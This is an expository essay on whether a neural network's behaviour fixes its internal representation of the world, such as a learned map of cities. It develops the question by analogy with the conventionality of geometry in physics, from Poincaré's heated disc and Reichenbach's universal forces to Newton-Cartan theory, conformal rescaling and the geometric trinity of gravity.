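# Does behaviour fix an AI system's internal picture of the world? A comparison with the choice of geometry in physics

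## What does it mean to say that behaviour leaves a representation open?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The intermediate numbers often carry information about the world outside the program. A researcher who wants to know how the network represents that world can study its outputs or these intermediate numbers. The question of how much the outputs alone reveal about the network's internal representation resembles an older question in the philosophy of physics about how much the observed motion of bodies reveals about the geometry of space and time.

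Two networks could give the same distance for every pair of cities and still represent the cities differently. One might lay them out as an atlas does, while the other makes the whole layout three times too wide from east to west and corrects for this in a later stage of its arithmetic. This pair is invented, but networks that answer such questions exist. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small networks on lines such as `dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769`, in which each code stands for one of 5,075 real cities. The networks never saw a coordinate, so any layout that forms inside them has to come from the training lines alone.

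### Inside a network

A network does its arithmetic in stages called layers, each consisting of many units. A unit multiplies each number from the layer before by a factor called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers that a layer produces are its activations, which change from input to input. Weights and activations together make up the network's internals. Its behaviour is the outputs it gives for its inputs.

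If a layer has two units, each input produces two activations, which one can plot as a point on paper. Layers in large models have thousands of units, so the point lies in a space with thousands of dimensions, where distance and direction still make sense. This is why people talk about the "layout" of cities inside a model.

A representation is a pattern in the activations that carries information about something and that the model may use. Researchers disagree about whether the model must use that information for the pattern to count. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, compared the word's meanings across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science and found four conditions that definitions draw on: an internal state carries information, the information is useful for the system's goals, it is in a format that later stages can process, and the system actually uses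 it. For example, a rat's brain might hold a detailed record of the texture of a maze's walls, even if the texture has no bearing on where the food is. Machine-learning researchers often call such a record a representation, while some philosophers use the word only if the record affects what the rat does.

*The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) distinguishes a functional sense of representation, in which an internal pattern affects behaviour, from a relational sense, in which a model resembles or corresponds to its target. People who say that a network contains a "map" of the world usually mean both that an internal pattern affects its answers and that the pattern is shaped like the Earth.

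Researchers have a tool for testing each half of the definition. A probe is a small model trained to read a property, such as a city's latitude, from activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information. An intervention changes activations or weights to test the effect on the output. If the output shifts in the expected way, the network was using what the researcher changed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) counts it as a distinct kind of error to present a probe's success in reading a concept as showing that the network computes with it.

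### Which layout does the network use?

Some numbers make the invented case easier to judge. Let city Q lie 300 km east of city P, and let R lie 400 km north of P, on ground flat enough to ignore the curve of the Earth. Q and R are then 500 km apart. The two networks hold the cities in a layer with two units, in hundreds of kilometres:

| City | Activations in network A | Activations in network B |
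|---|---|---|
| P | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Q | (3, 0) | (9, 0) |
| R | (0, 4) | (0, 4) |

The weights after this layer are the same in both networks, except that those attached to the first unit are a third as large in B, so both networks print 300, 400 and 500. A reparameterisation is a change to the internals that a second change cancels, so that every output stays the same. An invariant is a quantity that keeps its value under every reparameterisation considered. For example, stretching preserves midpoints, so a city halfway between two others in A is also halfway between them in B. It does not preserve nearness, since the closest point to P is Q in A and R in B.

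Probes give little help in deciding which of these layouts is "the one the model uses". Under Park's working definition, a network has a world representation if some probe can recover every city's coordinates from its internal state, so A and B both have one. Interventions help more. Suppose network B also stored every city's exact coordinates in two spare units whose outgoing weights were all zero. A probe would find those coordinates, but changing them would leave every answer the same, which is a good reason to say that B does not use them. Changing B's stretched pair of activations, however, does affect its answers. For example, raising Q's first activation from 9 to 12 makes B print 400 km as the distance from P to Q.

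So B uses the stretched pair. That pair can be described as a distorted map, which the later weights correct, or as an accurate map with different scales on its two axes, which the later weights take into account. Both descriptions fit every number in the network.

They differ in the metric, the rule that assigns lengths and angles. For example, a degree of longitude covers about 111 km at the equator but about half that at the latitude of Oslo, so the same step in coordinates stands for different lengths in different places. The ordinary metric on a flat sheet is Pythagoras's rule, under which the square of a length is Δx² + Δy², where Δx and Δy are the differences in the two coordinates. The map is distorted if network B's activations are measured this way, but exact if the square of a length is taken to be (Δx/3)² + Δy² instead. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural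 Representation Spaces*, points out that researchers who compare activations commonly assume the Pythagorean rule, although nothing in the network's function singles it out.

Curvature measures how far a geometry departs from that of a flat sheet. For example, a triangle on a globe can have one corner at the North Pole and the other two on the equator, a quarter of the way round from each other. All three of its angles are then right angles, which is impossible for a triangle on a flat sheet. Stretching a flat sheet evenly, as in network B, changes its lengths and angles but leaves it flat.

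### Three bodies of evidence

Evidence underdetermines an answer when it supports two or more incompatible accounts equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. You can rule out six oranges, but you cannot tell whether they bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples without looking in the bag. Whether a case of underdetermination is serious depends on whether further evidence could settle it, so for a neural network we need to be clear about which evidence we are considering.

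Any test yields a finite sample of outputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define behavioural study as the study of a model through input-output pairs from a finite test set. Park's cities form nearly 12.9 million pairs, and two networks could agree on ten thousand of them and disagree on many of the rest. Barez and colleagues warn that of two models with identical behaviour, one may rely on robust features and the other on a brittle shortcut. This is a sound warning about test sets, but a shortcut that fails on some untested input is also a difference in behaviour, and a longer test could expose it.

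A system's complete input-output function gives its output for every possible input. For distance questions about 5,075 cities, the function could be printed as a table, but a language model has far too many possible prompts for that, so its function serves as an ideal limit on what behaviour could ever reveal. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) hold a network's function fixed over its entire input domain and ask how far it constrains the geometry of the activations. Networks A and B give the same output for every possible input, so asking more questions will never distinguish them.

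The full internals are the weights together with the activations for each input. They include everything else, since the weights determine every activation, every output and the result of every intervention. Anyone with all the weights could in principle calculate what a given change would do before making it. Researchers carry out interventions because nobody can predict the results just by reading billions of weights.

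Something is identifiable if the evidence fixes it uniquely, either exactly or up to a named set of transformations. If the evidence left open only how much the layout of the cities was stretched along each of the two axes, the layout would be identifiable up to stretching. The term comes from statistics, where it has a precise meaning relative to a stated model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that the term is still only an analogy in the study of networks, because nobody has yet formulated the whole field as an explicit problem of statistical inference.

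### The internals and their description

Talk of a model's "real map" runs together two questions that need separate answers.

One question is whether behaviour fixes the internals. Theiss and colleagues ask this about the complete function, and the invented networks show how the answer could be no.

The other question is about description. If we know every weight and activation in a single network, is there one correct account of what the activations represent? *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) asks a closely related question, whether the standards that researchers apply to explanations of a trained network guarantee a unique explanation of a given behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal pattern itself, from its content,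 which is what the pattern stands for. Opening a network lets us see the vehicles, but we still have to say what gives them their content. Candidates include the inputs that produce a pattern, the outputs it leads to and its relations to other patterns.

Whether behaviour fixes a network's internals is a separate question from whether those internals fix a single description. Someone who inspects network B can see that it is not network A and still argue about whether the map is distorted or merely has unequal scales. Conversely, behaviour might leave many possible internals open, each of which allows only one description.

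Two descriptions can differ without conflicting, as when the same distance is given in miles and in kilometres. Méloux and colleagues therefore call two explanations incompatible only if they share a goal and a way of simplifying but posit different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Williams and colleagues go further and question whether a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is correct. If that comparison is right, some apparent underdetermination only reflects different purposes. But this does not obviously explain the case of network B, where both descriptions concern the same two activations and serve the same purpose. It is hard to tell whether they disagree about something or differ only as miles and kilometres do.

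### The argument from physics

Philosophers of physics have argued over a problem with the same structure, which takes two more terms to explain. A field is a quantity that has a value at every place, such as the temperature in a room or the electromagnetic field, which exerts forces on charged particles. Field dynamics are the equations that describe how a field changes from place to place and over time, for instance how warmth spreads out from a radiator. In relativity, the metric is defined on spacetime, which is space and time taken together, and it assigns durations as well as lengths.

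Suppose every measurement with rods, clocks and moving bodies fits a theory with one geometry. Someone can then replace that geometry with another and cancel the effect of the change elsewhere in the theory, either by adjusting the field dynamics or by adding what the philosopher Hans Reichenbach called a universal force, an influence that distorts all measuring instruments alike. The two theories predict the same readings, so the readings give no reason to prefer one over the other.

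Weatherall and Manchak (2013), in *The Geometry of Conventionality*, trace this argument through Poincaré, Schlick, Reichenbach, Carnap and Grünbaum, and dispute how far it applies. None of these philosophers was writing about neural networks. In the parallel, the layout of the activations would correspond to the geometry, the later weights to the universal force, and the outputs to the instrument readings. Cain applies the physicists' language of gauge freedom and metric tensors to networks, but no published work appears to set out the comparison with Reichenbach's argument in full, and the comparison may well break down. One clear difference is that engineers can read every weight in network B, whereas physicists cannot inspect the metric of spacetime directly.

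This matters to anyone who claims to have found a model's real map of the world. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on network A, recovers the atlas and claims to have shown how networks that answer distance questions picture the Earth. The same probe applied to network B would put Q 900 km from P, even though B gives the same answers as A, so her finding is only about A's weights. If she says instead that network A represents Q as nearer to P than R is, she also relies on a metric and must justify choosing that one. Researchers have published similar claims about large language models, and *World Properties without World Models* (2026) questions how much of the evidence requires a map at all.

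Williams and colleagues describe the hope that researchers will detect unsafe processing from a model's internals when its behaviour gives no sign of it. But a detector built for one model's internal layout could misread another model that behaves identically. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a more modest position that requires less evidence, on which researchers may use the features they extract for prediction and control without claiming that these are the model's real concepts.

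## How can several geometries fit the same field dynamics?

In network B, the later weights corrected for the stretch in the map. Similarly, if someone changes the geometry of a physical theory, another part of the theory has to make up for the change. Depending on the theory, that part can be a law about how rods expand, a force, a particle's mass or the way gravity deflects bodies from straight paths.

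### Poincaré's heated disc

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré, in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902), imagined a world inside a large sphere that is hottest at the centre and falls to absolute zero at the edge. If the sphere has radius R, the temperature at distance r from the centre is proportional to R² − r². The length of every object is proportional to its temperature, whatever its material, and adjusts at once when the object moves. A flat slice through the centre is easier to work with. If this disc has radius 1, the length of a rod is proportional to 1 − r².

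A rod carried outwards from the centre has three quarters of its original length at r = 0.5 and only 19% of it at r = 0.9. The inhabitants shrink along with their rods, so nothing looks smaller to them. They measure a distance by counting how many rods fit into it, and more rods fit where rods are short. For a short step |dx| on the disc, their count is

ds = 2|dx| / (1 − r²).

The 2 only sets the unit of length. The steps along a straight line from the centre add up to a measured distance of ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which is 1.10 at r = 0.5, 2.94 at r = 0.9 and 7.60 at r = 0.999. The distance grows without limit towards the edge, so an inhabitant who walks outwards takes ever shorter steps and never reaches it.

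The inhabitants' measurements of circles also disagree with school geometry. Seen from outside, the circle at r = 0.5 has a circumference of 3.14. The inhabitants measure 8.38 because their rods are shorter there. They measure the radius as 1.10, and on a flat surface a circle with that radius would have a circumference of 6.90. The gap is much wider at r = 0.9, where they measure a circumference of 59.5 and a flat surface would give 18.5.

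These numbers exactly match a hyperbolic plane, a curved surface on which a circle's circumference exceeds 2π times its radius and a triangle's angles add up to less than 180°. A circle of radius ρ on this plane has circumference 2π sinh ρ, which is 8.38 when ρ is 1.10.

The shortest routes also change. For two points at r = 0.9 that lie at right angles to each other as seen from the centre, the line that looks straight from outside measures 6.08. The route through the centre, where rods are longer, measures 5.89. The shortest route is an arc that bends towards the centre and measures 5.20. Poincaré also made the refractive index vary across his world so that light follows these arcs. An inhabitant who checks whether a path is straight by looking along it will therefore agree with one who counts rods.

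The inhabitants could conclude that they live on a hyperbolic plane with rigid rods, or on a flat disc with a temperature field that shrinks rods and bends light. Every measurement they make fits both accounts. Lecture slides from NYU summarise the argument as (G & P) ⇒ observations, where G is a geometry and P is the set of physical theories that govern the measuring instruments. Anyone who changes G can keep the same observations by also changing P. In the flat-disc account, P consists of the laws of thermal expansion and refraction.

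The stretch on the disc varies from place to place, so it can turn a flat surface into a curved one, whereas the even stretch in network B left the layout flat.

### Reichenbach's theorem theta

If ordinary heat warmed the disc unevenly, someone who carried a brass rod and a glass rod around it would see the brass one change length about twice as much, and would suspect a temperature field. Poincaré ruled this out by making all materials expand alike. *Spacetime Conventionalism Revisited* (2023) quotes a similar remark by Reichenbach, that if every material had the same coefficient of expansion, nothing would distinguish a field of heat from a geometry of space. A universal force is the general version of such a field.

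In 1928 Reichenbach generalized Poincaré's example into a claim he called theorem θ (theta). *Conventionalism in general relativity?* (Mulder 2026) quotes it in full. According to the theorem, if measuring instruments conform to a geometry G′, then for any other geometry G we can imagine a universal force F that deforms all the instruments so that G is the actual geometry even though they indicate G′. The theorem therefore allows every alternative to the measured geometry, not just the one in Poincaré's example. Philosophers dispute whether it holds in relativity.

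Reichenbach also gave a formula, which Pitts (2018), in *Space-time Philosophy Reconstructed via Massive Nordström Scalar Gravities?*, writes as

g′ + F = g.

Here g′ is the metric that the instruments indicate and g is the metric that someone prefers. On the disc, g′ is hyperbolic and g could be flat. If we choose units so that the two metrics agree at the centre, a short step |dx| at r = 0.5 has a squared length of 7.11|dx|² under g′ and 4|dx|² under g, so F must contribute −3.11|dx|². F is zero at the centre and about −107|dx|² at r = 0.9. Any metric can be subtracted from any other, so a suitable F always exists, but this does not show that F acts on bodies as a force does.

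### Newtonian gravity with and without a force

Gravity is a candidate for a universal force because it gives every body the same acceleration. In a vacuum, for example, a lead ball and a wooden ball fall side by side. According to Weatherall and Manchak, the philosopher Clark Glymour observed in 1977 that one can regard Newton's gravitational force as a universal force in Reichenbach's sense. If so, it should be possible to remove the force by changing the geometry.

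In Newton's theory, spacetime is flat, and a body free of forces moves in a straight line at constant speed. Gravity pulls bodies off these lines. For motion in one direction,

d²x/dt² = −dφ/dx,

where φ is the gravitational potential, a field whose slope gives the strength of gravity at each place. Now move the gravitational term to the other side:

d²x/dt² + dφ/dx = 0.

The equation gives the same numbers, but there is no longer a force on the right-hand side. We can read it as describing a body that moves as straight as it can through a curved spacetime. On this reading, dφ/dx is part of the connection, the rule that determines which paths count as straight. The mathematician Élie Cartan developed this idea in the 1920s into what is now called Newton-Cartan theory.

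A stone dropped from a tower falls 4.9 m in the first second and 19.6 m in the first two. In Newton's theory, the ground is at rest (if we ignore the Earth's rotation) and the stone accelerates towards it. In Newton-Cartan theory, the falling stone does not accelerate. The ground accelerates upwards at 9.8 m/s², because the rock beneath pushes it off the straight path it would otherwise follow. Both theories predict these distances.

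The curvature shows up when two stones fall side by side. If they are dropped 100 m apart and fall for ten seconds without air resistance, they end up about 8 mm closer together. Newton's explanation is that gravity pulls each stone towards the centre of the Earth, so the forces point in slightly different directions. In Newton-Cartan theory, the stones follow straight paths that start out parallel and then converge, which can only happen in a curved geometry. Lines of longitude on a globe are likewise parallel at the equator and meet at the pole.

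The law that links gravity to matter also has to change. Newton's theory uses Poisson's equation, ∇²φ = 4πGρ, in which the density of matter, ρ, determines the potential, φ (G is now the gravitational constant). In the corresponding Newton-Cartan equation, ρ determines the curvature of the connection.

The two accounts here agree about every distance and duration and disagree only about the connection, whereas the two accounts of Poincaré's disc disagree about the lengths of rods. This is possible in Newtonian physics because time and space have separate measures, and infinitely many connections are compatible with both.

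Weatherall and Manchak proved that, for each of these connections that has no torsion, exactly one force field accounts for the paths that bodies actually take. For instance, one could attribute half of the Earth's gravity to the connection, so that a body falling at 4.9 m/s² counts as unaccelerated, and attribute the remaining 4.9 m/s² to a force.

The offsetting force has the same mathematical form as the electromagnetic force on charged particles, except that every body has the same "charge". In the special case where the connection is flat and some further conditions hold, the force is the gradient of a potential that obeys Poisson's equation, as in Newton's own theory.

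### Rescaling the metric in Maxwell's theory

Maxwell's equations, the field dynamics of electricity and magnetism, allow a change of metric that needs no new force. The change multiplies the metric g by Ω², where Ω is any smooth, positive function of position and time. This multiplies every small length and duration by Ω. The metric on Poincaré's disc comes from a flat metric in this way, with Ω = 2/(1 − r²).

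Physicists call such a rescaling conformal. It changes the geometry itself. Dąbrowski, Garecki and Blaschke (2008) stress in *Conformal transformations and conformal invariance in gravitation* that a conformal rescaling alters the distances between points of spacetime, while a change of coordinates only relabels the points. Angles are invariants of the rescaling, just as midpoints were invariants of the stretch in network B. The rescaling also preserves the causal structure, meaning which events a signal at or below the speed of light can connect.

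The action explains why Maxwell's equations survive. It is a single number that physicists calculate for each conceivable history of a field. The histories that can occur are those for which a tiny change makes almost no difference to the action, just as a tiny step at the top of a hill makes almost no difference to your height. The field equations follow from this condition, so if a change of geometry leaves the action the same for every history, it also leaves the field equations the same.

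In a region without charges, the action of the electromagnetic field is

S = −¼ ∫ √−g gᵃᶜ gᵇᵈ F_ab F_cd d⁴x.

The integral runs over the four dimensions of spacetime, and each index (a, b, c and d) takes four values, one for each dimension. Côté, Faraoni and Giusti (2019), in *Revisiting the conformal invariance of Maxwell's equations in curved spacetime*, work out what a rescaling does to each factor:

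| Factor | What it is | After g becomes Ω²g |
|---|---|---|
| √−g | converts a volume in coordinates into a true spacetime volume | multiplied by Ω⁴ |
| gᵃᶜ | the inverse of the metric | multiplied by Ω⁻² |
| gᵇᵈ | the inverse of the metric again | multiplied by Ω⁻² |
| F_ab and F_cd | the electric and magnetic fields | unchanged |

The powers of Ω cancel, since Ω⁴ × Ω⁻² × Ω⁻² = 1. For example, if every length triples, the volume factor grows 81-fold and each inverse metric shrinks to a ninth. The result holds even if Ω varies, because F_ab depends only on how the electromagnetic potential changes from point to point, not on the metric, so the formula contains no derivatives of Ω.

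This works only in four dimensions. The volume factor gains one power of Ω for each dimension, so in five dimensions the action would keep an extra factor of Ω. *Free Hyperboloidal Evolution of the Einstein-Maxwell-Klein-Gordon System* (2025) reaches the same conclusion from the field equations, where a leftover term carries the factor n − 4 in n dimensions. Côté and colleagues also show that the equations keep their form in the presence of charges, provided the electric current changes by the right power of Ω.

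They attribute the result to the fact that photons, the particles of light, have no mass. A particle's mass sets a natural length, but the electromagnetic field has no such length to compare a rescaled distance with. An experimenter using only light could therefore map the causal structure of spacetime but could not determine Ω.

Light's insensitivity to rescaling of the metric helped to refute a theory of gravity that the physicist Gunnar Nordström proposed in the 1910s. In his theory, matter moves in a flat metric multiplied by a varying factor. Such a factor does not affect light that obeys Maxwell's equations, so the theory predicts that starlight will pass the Sun without bending. As Pitts recounts, observations in 1919 showed that it does bend, in agreement with Einstein's theory. The path of light therefore cannot be used to tell Nordström's metric from a flat one, though it can be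 used to tell either from Einstein's, because no rescaling makes Einstein's metric near the Sun flat.

### What happens when particles have mass

Mass spoils the cancellation. The simplest example is a scalar field ψ, which has a single number at each point. Faraoni and Nadeau, in *The (pseudo)issue of the conformal frame revisited*, consider one that obeys

□ψ − (R/6)ψ − m²ψ = 0.

Here □ψ combines the field's second derivatives in time and space, as in the equation for any wave, R measures the curvature of spacetime, and m is the mass of the field's particles. Let g become Ω²g again, and replace ψ with a rescaled field ψ̃ = ψ/Ω. Writing □̃ and R̃ for the wave operator and the curvature of the new metric, the first two terms turn out to be equal to

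Ω³ [□̃ψ̃ − (R̃/6)ψ̃].

The mass term is m²ψ = m²Ωψ̃, which is the same as Ω³(m/Ω)²ψ̃. Dividing everything by Ω³ leaves

□̃ψ̃ − (R̃/6)ψ̃ − (m/Ω)²ψ̃ = 0.

This is the original equation with m/Ω in place of m. The new geometry therefore fits the field as well as the old one, provided the mass varies as m/Ω. If the mass must have the same fixed value in both geometries, the rescaled field satisfies a different equation, and we can no longer choose freely between the two geometries.

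When Ω varies, the wave operator produces extra terms that contain the slope of Ω. The change in the R/6 term cancels them exactly. Hammad, Sadeghi and colleagues (2020) find in *What can we learn from the conformal noninvariance of the Klein-Gordon equation?* that without the R/6 term, no rescaling of ψ by a power of Ω preserves the equation, even when the mass is zero. The field must therefore be massless and also respond to curvature through the R/6 term.

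Hammad and colleagues give a simple argument for why the mass should vary as m/Ω. In quantum theory, each particle has a Compton wavelength, h/mc, where h is Planck's constant and c is the speed of light. This is a physical length, so it must grow by a factor of Ω when all other lengths do. If h and c stay fixed, m must shrink by the same factor. *Could a so far ignored symmetry of the classical laws of gravity* (2025) reports that the equations for fermions, such as electrons, and for the particles that carry forces keep their form if masses vary from point to point in this way, but not if masses are constant.

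Measuring a proton's mass wouldn't reveal whether masses vary, because the measurement compares it with a standard mass. If Ω is 2, both masses are half as large, so their ratio stays the same. Faraoni and Nadeau trace this argument to a 1962 paper by Robert Dicke, who treated a conformal rescaling as a change of units that can differ from place to place. They add that a theory with the new metric and fixed masses makes different predictions, and they blame much of the debate about which metric is "physical" on authors who confuse this theory with Dicke's.

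A varying mass also affects motion, so massive bodies in the new geometry no longer follow the straightest available paths. Faraoni and Nadeau show that the deviation depends on the slope of the mass divided by the mass. This ratio is the same for a proton and an electron, so both deviate equally, as one would expect from a universal force. Light follows the same paths as before.

The expanding universe is a large-scale example. In the simplest models, its metric is a flat spacetime metric multiplied by a², where a is the size of the universe relative to today. Suppose a distant atom emitted light when a was ½. In the usual account, the light's wavelength doubled on the way to us as space expanded. In the rescaled account, space does not expand and the wavelength stayed the same, but the electrons in the distant atom had half their present mass. Atoms with lighter electrons emit light of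 longer wavelengths, in this case twice as long. An astronomer would record the same spectrum either way.

Someone who prefers the rescaled metric has to rewrite the equations of gravity as well as those of matter, because Einstein's equations do not keep their form under a rescaling. Dąbrowski and colleagues, for example, start with a flat spacetime containing no matter and rescale it into an expanding universe. Einstein's equations then balance only if one adds a term, built from Ω, that acts like a form of matter.

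### General relativity without curvature

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, explains falling bodies by the curvature of spacetime. Two other theories predict the same motions in a spacetime with no curvature. They have the same metric as general relativity, so they give the same distances and durations, but they have a different connection. Physicists call the three theories the geometric trinity of gravity.

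For a given metric, only one connection has no torsion and preserves lengths and angles. General relativity uses this connection, and each of the other two theories drops one of the two conditions.

A connection can also be understood as a rule for moving an arrow from place to place while keeping it "the same". Three such rules on a globe illustrate the conditions.

The usual rule is to keep the arrow as straight as the surface allows. An arrow carried this way around the triangle with three right angles, from the North Pole to the equator, along it and back, returns turned by 90°, and this change is called curvature.

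Another rule is to keep the arrow's length and compass bearing the same. An arrow that points north-east then still points north-east after any round trip, so this rule has no curvature. But it does have torsion, which means that parallelograms fail to close. Suppose two walkers start together at latitude 60° north. One goes 100 km east and then 100 km north, while the other goes 100 km north and then 100 km east. They end up about 2.7 km apart, because the lines of longitude get closer together towards the pole.

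The remaining rule is to keep the arrow spanning the same number of degrees of latitude and longitude, as if sliding it across a map with a square grid. Round trips again leave the arrow unchanged. Parallelograms close, since going one degree east and one degree north leads to the same point in either order. But an arrow that spans one degree of longitude gets shorter as it moves towards a pole. This failure to preserve lengths is called non-metricity.

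The same globe, with the same distances on it, can have curvature, torsion or non-metricity, depending on the rule for moving arrows. The theory based on torsion is the teleparallel equivalent of general relativity, and the one based on non-metricity is the symmetric teleparallel equivalent. Cartan devised the original version of teleparallel gravity, according to *Is Spacetime Curved?* (Mulder and Read, 2024). Einstein worked on it around 1930, hoping to unify gravity with electromagnetism, but the project was later abandoned.

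*Is the geometric trinity of gravity a problematic case of underdetermination?* (Mulder, 2025) compares how three theories explain the fall of an apple, which hits the ground at the same moment in all of them. In general relativity, the Earth curves spacetime and the apple follows a straightest path through it. In the theory with torsion, the Earth's mass produces torsion, which makes the apple deviate from the straight paths. In the theory with non-metricity, the apple follows a straight path of the connection, but the length of its velocity changes as it falls, and clocks and rulers register this change as acceleration.

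The reason for the agreement lies in the actions. General relativity's action adds up the curvature R over a region of spacetime. The theory with torsion has an action that adds up a quantity T built from the torsion. Mulder and Read give the relation between the two:

T = −R + a divergence.

The minus sign is a convention that physicists absorb into the definition of the action. A divergence measures how much of some flow leaves each point. If you divide a tank of water into small boxes and add up the net outflow from all of them, the flows between boxes cancel, because whatever leaves one box enters its neighbour. Only the flow through the tank's walls remains. Similarly, adding up a divergence over a region of spacetime leaves only a boundary term, a quantity that depends on what happens at the region's edge.

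A boundary term cannot affect the field equations. For example, suppose a particle of mass 1 moves from x = 0 to x = 2 in one second. Its action is the sum of ½v² over the trip, where v is its velocity. At a steady speed, the action is 2. If the particle starts slowly and speeds up, following x = 2t², the action is 2.67.

We can now add the term xv to the quantity being summed. This is the rate of change of ½x², so over the whole trip it contributes ½ × 2² − ½ × 0² = 2, however the particle moves in between. The two actions become 4 and 4.67. Every path between the same endpoints gains the same amount, so the steady path still has the least action, and the equation of motion still gives constant velocity.

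Field equations likewise come from comparing histories that differ inside a region but agree near its edge. The boundary term is the same for all these histories, so general relativity and the theory with torsion have the same field equations for the metric. Mulder reports that the action of the theory with non-metricity also differs from general relativity's only by a boundary term, so this theory has the same field equations for the metric too.

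Evidence for Einstein's field equations therefore supports all three theories equally. Wolf, Sanchioni and Read review this evidence in *Underdetermination in Classic and Modern Tests of General Relativity*, and all three theories pass every test. The evidence includes gravitational waves, the bending of starlight by 1.75 arcseconds at the edge of the Sun, and the slow turning of Mercury's orbit, of which 43 arcseconds per century had no explanation before Einstein.

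The equivalence holds only on spacetimes where one can choose a consistent set of directions everywhere, because the theory with torsion requires such a choice. The compass rule fails to provide one on the Earth's surface, since there is no east or north at the poles. Mulder notes that the spacetimes physicists consider realistic, including those of black holes and expanding universes, meet this requirement. The theories may also disagree about quantities that depend on the boundary term itself. Wolf and colleagues cite calculations in which the theories agree about one such quantity, the entropy of a black hole, but regard the general question as open.

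## How far does this freedom reach, and what do philosophers conclude from it?

According to Reichenbach's theorem θ, any geometry can replace the one that instruments indicate, provided a suitable universal force makes up the difference. The examples so far are much less general. They also make up for the change of geometry in very different ways, from a gravitational pull to a varying mass, and not all of these obviously count as forces. Weatherall and Manchak therefore asked whether a universal force can always make up for a change of geometry if "force" keeps its ordinary meaning in physics. They proved that it can in Newtonian physics, as long as the measures of time and space stay fixed, but that it cannot in relativity.

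### What a force has to do

They model ordinary forces on the electromagnetic force. The force on a body is proportional to its acceleration, so one is zero exactly when the other is. The force field is a rule that determines the force on a body from its velocity. This rule is linear, which means that if one velocity is the sum of two others, the force for it is the sum of the forces for those two. Mathematicians call such a rule a tensor of rank 2.

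Reichenbach's own F, the difference between two metrics, does not behave like this. Weatherall and Manchak take a flat spacetime and rescale it by Ω = x² + ½, where x is position along one direction. Where x is 1/√2, Ω is exactly 1, so the two metrics agree and F is zero. But acceleration also depends on how Ω changes nearby. A body at rest there is unaccelerated relative to the flat metric but accelerating relative to the rescaled one, so F would have to push the body even though F is zero there.

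The trade-off between Newton's theory and Newton-Cartan theory avoids this problem because it changes only the connection, and the force that compensates for the change is an ordinary one.

### Why relativity is stricter

In relativity, each metric is compatible with only one connection without torsion, so anyone who wants a different one must also change the metric. Weatherall and Manchak considered conformal rescalings, which at least preserve the causal structure, and proved that if the conformal factor Ω varies, no linear force field can make up for the change.

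A simple case shows the problem. Suppose that Ω is 1 at some point, increases towards the east at a rate k and does not change over time. Bodies drifting freely in the old geometry accelerate in the new one, and the force has to account for this acceleration. The acceleration is k for a body at rest, in units where the speed of light is 1. It is also k for a body moving north or south at 60% of the speed of light, because Ω does not change in that direction.

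In relativity, a velocity has a time component and three space components. The time component is 1 for a body at rest and 1.25 for a body at 60% of the speed of light. Adding the northward and southward velocities cancels their space components and leaves 2.5 times the velocity of the body at rest. If the force field is linear and each body has a mass of 1, the forces on the two moving bodies must add up to 2.5k, but each body needs a force of k, for a total of 2k. Newtonian physics avoids this conflict because the time component of every velocity is 1, so both sums are 2k. Weatherall and Manchak's proof makes the same kind of comparison for arbitrary velocities.

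The theorem doesn't rule out the rescalings described in the last section. A world with the metric Ω²g and masses of m/Ω still contains the same motions as the original, but the effect that produces them isn't an ordinary force. Weatherall and Manchak themselves write down a field that produces these motions, a tensor of rank 3 because it takes the velocity as input twice. They don't claim to have refuted conventionalism, the view that the choice of geometry is a convention, since one can defend a convention about anything by postulating enough, "an evil demon, say". They conclude that alternative geometries require postulating more in relativity than in Newtonian physics, where a field much like the electromagnetic one is enough.

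### The assumptions and the objections to them

Dürr and Ben-Menahem (2022), in *Why Reichenbach wasn't entirely wrong, and Poincaré was almost right*, defend conventionalism against this result. They accept the proof but, as Mulder recounts, they deny that its assumptions are natural. Mulder's own list of the assumptions builds on theirs and adds the last row of this table:

| Assumption | What it requires | Objection or way out |
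|---|---|---|
| Conformal rescaling | The new metric is the old one multiplied by a varying factor | This is too restrictive, and a rescaling can also be read as a change to units that vary from place to place |
| Unit velocities | Each velocity has length 1 according to the new metric | Nothing requires this, since the same path can have velocities of other lengths |
| Standard force | The force depends linearly on velocity | A universal "effect" need not be a force |
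| Standard connection | The connection has no torsion and preserves lengths and angles | Physicists use other connections, as in the geometric trinity |
| Same set of points | Both geometries apply to one four-dimensional spacetime | Extra dimensions or a different topology may allow further rivals |

Dropping the conformal assumption helps conventionalists very little. Roberts (2025), in *The Conventionality of Geometry Is Merely Incomplete*, proved a theorem about any two metrics, whether or not one is a rescaling of the other. If a linear force field makes up for the difference between them, the field is zero everywhere and the two metrics have the same connection. Roberts also rejects the complaint about unit velocities, arguing that a proof that no field works even for unit velocities rules out more than a proof that no field works for all velocities. Mulder replies that Roberts uses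 velocities of unit length in the old metric, whereas Weatherall and Manchak use the new one, so Roberts's theorem does not straightforwardly include theirs.

To test the assumption about torsion, Mulder repeated the proof for connections that have it and again found that no linear force field relates two of them if their metrics differ by a varying factor. This doesn't undermine the teleparallel equivalent of general relativity, because that theory has the same metric as Einstein's. But the torsion term in its equation of motion is quadratic in the velocity, so Mulder concludes that torsion is not a force in the ordinary sense, although some physicists describe it as one.

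### One rival or every rival

Some of this dispute comes from confusing two claims that Mulder separates. The existence claim is that every geometry has at least one rival that predicts the same observations. The universality claim, of which theorem θ is an example, is that any geometry can replace any other in this way. One geometry that cannot replace another is enough to refute the universality claim, but refuting the existence claim requires showing that some geometry has no such rival at all.

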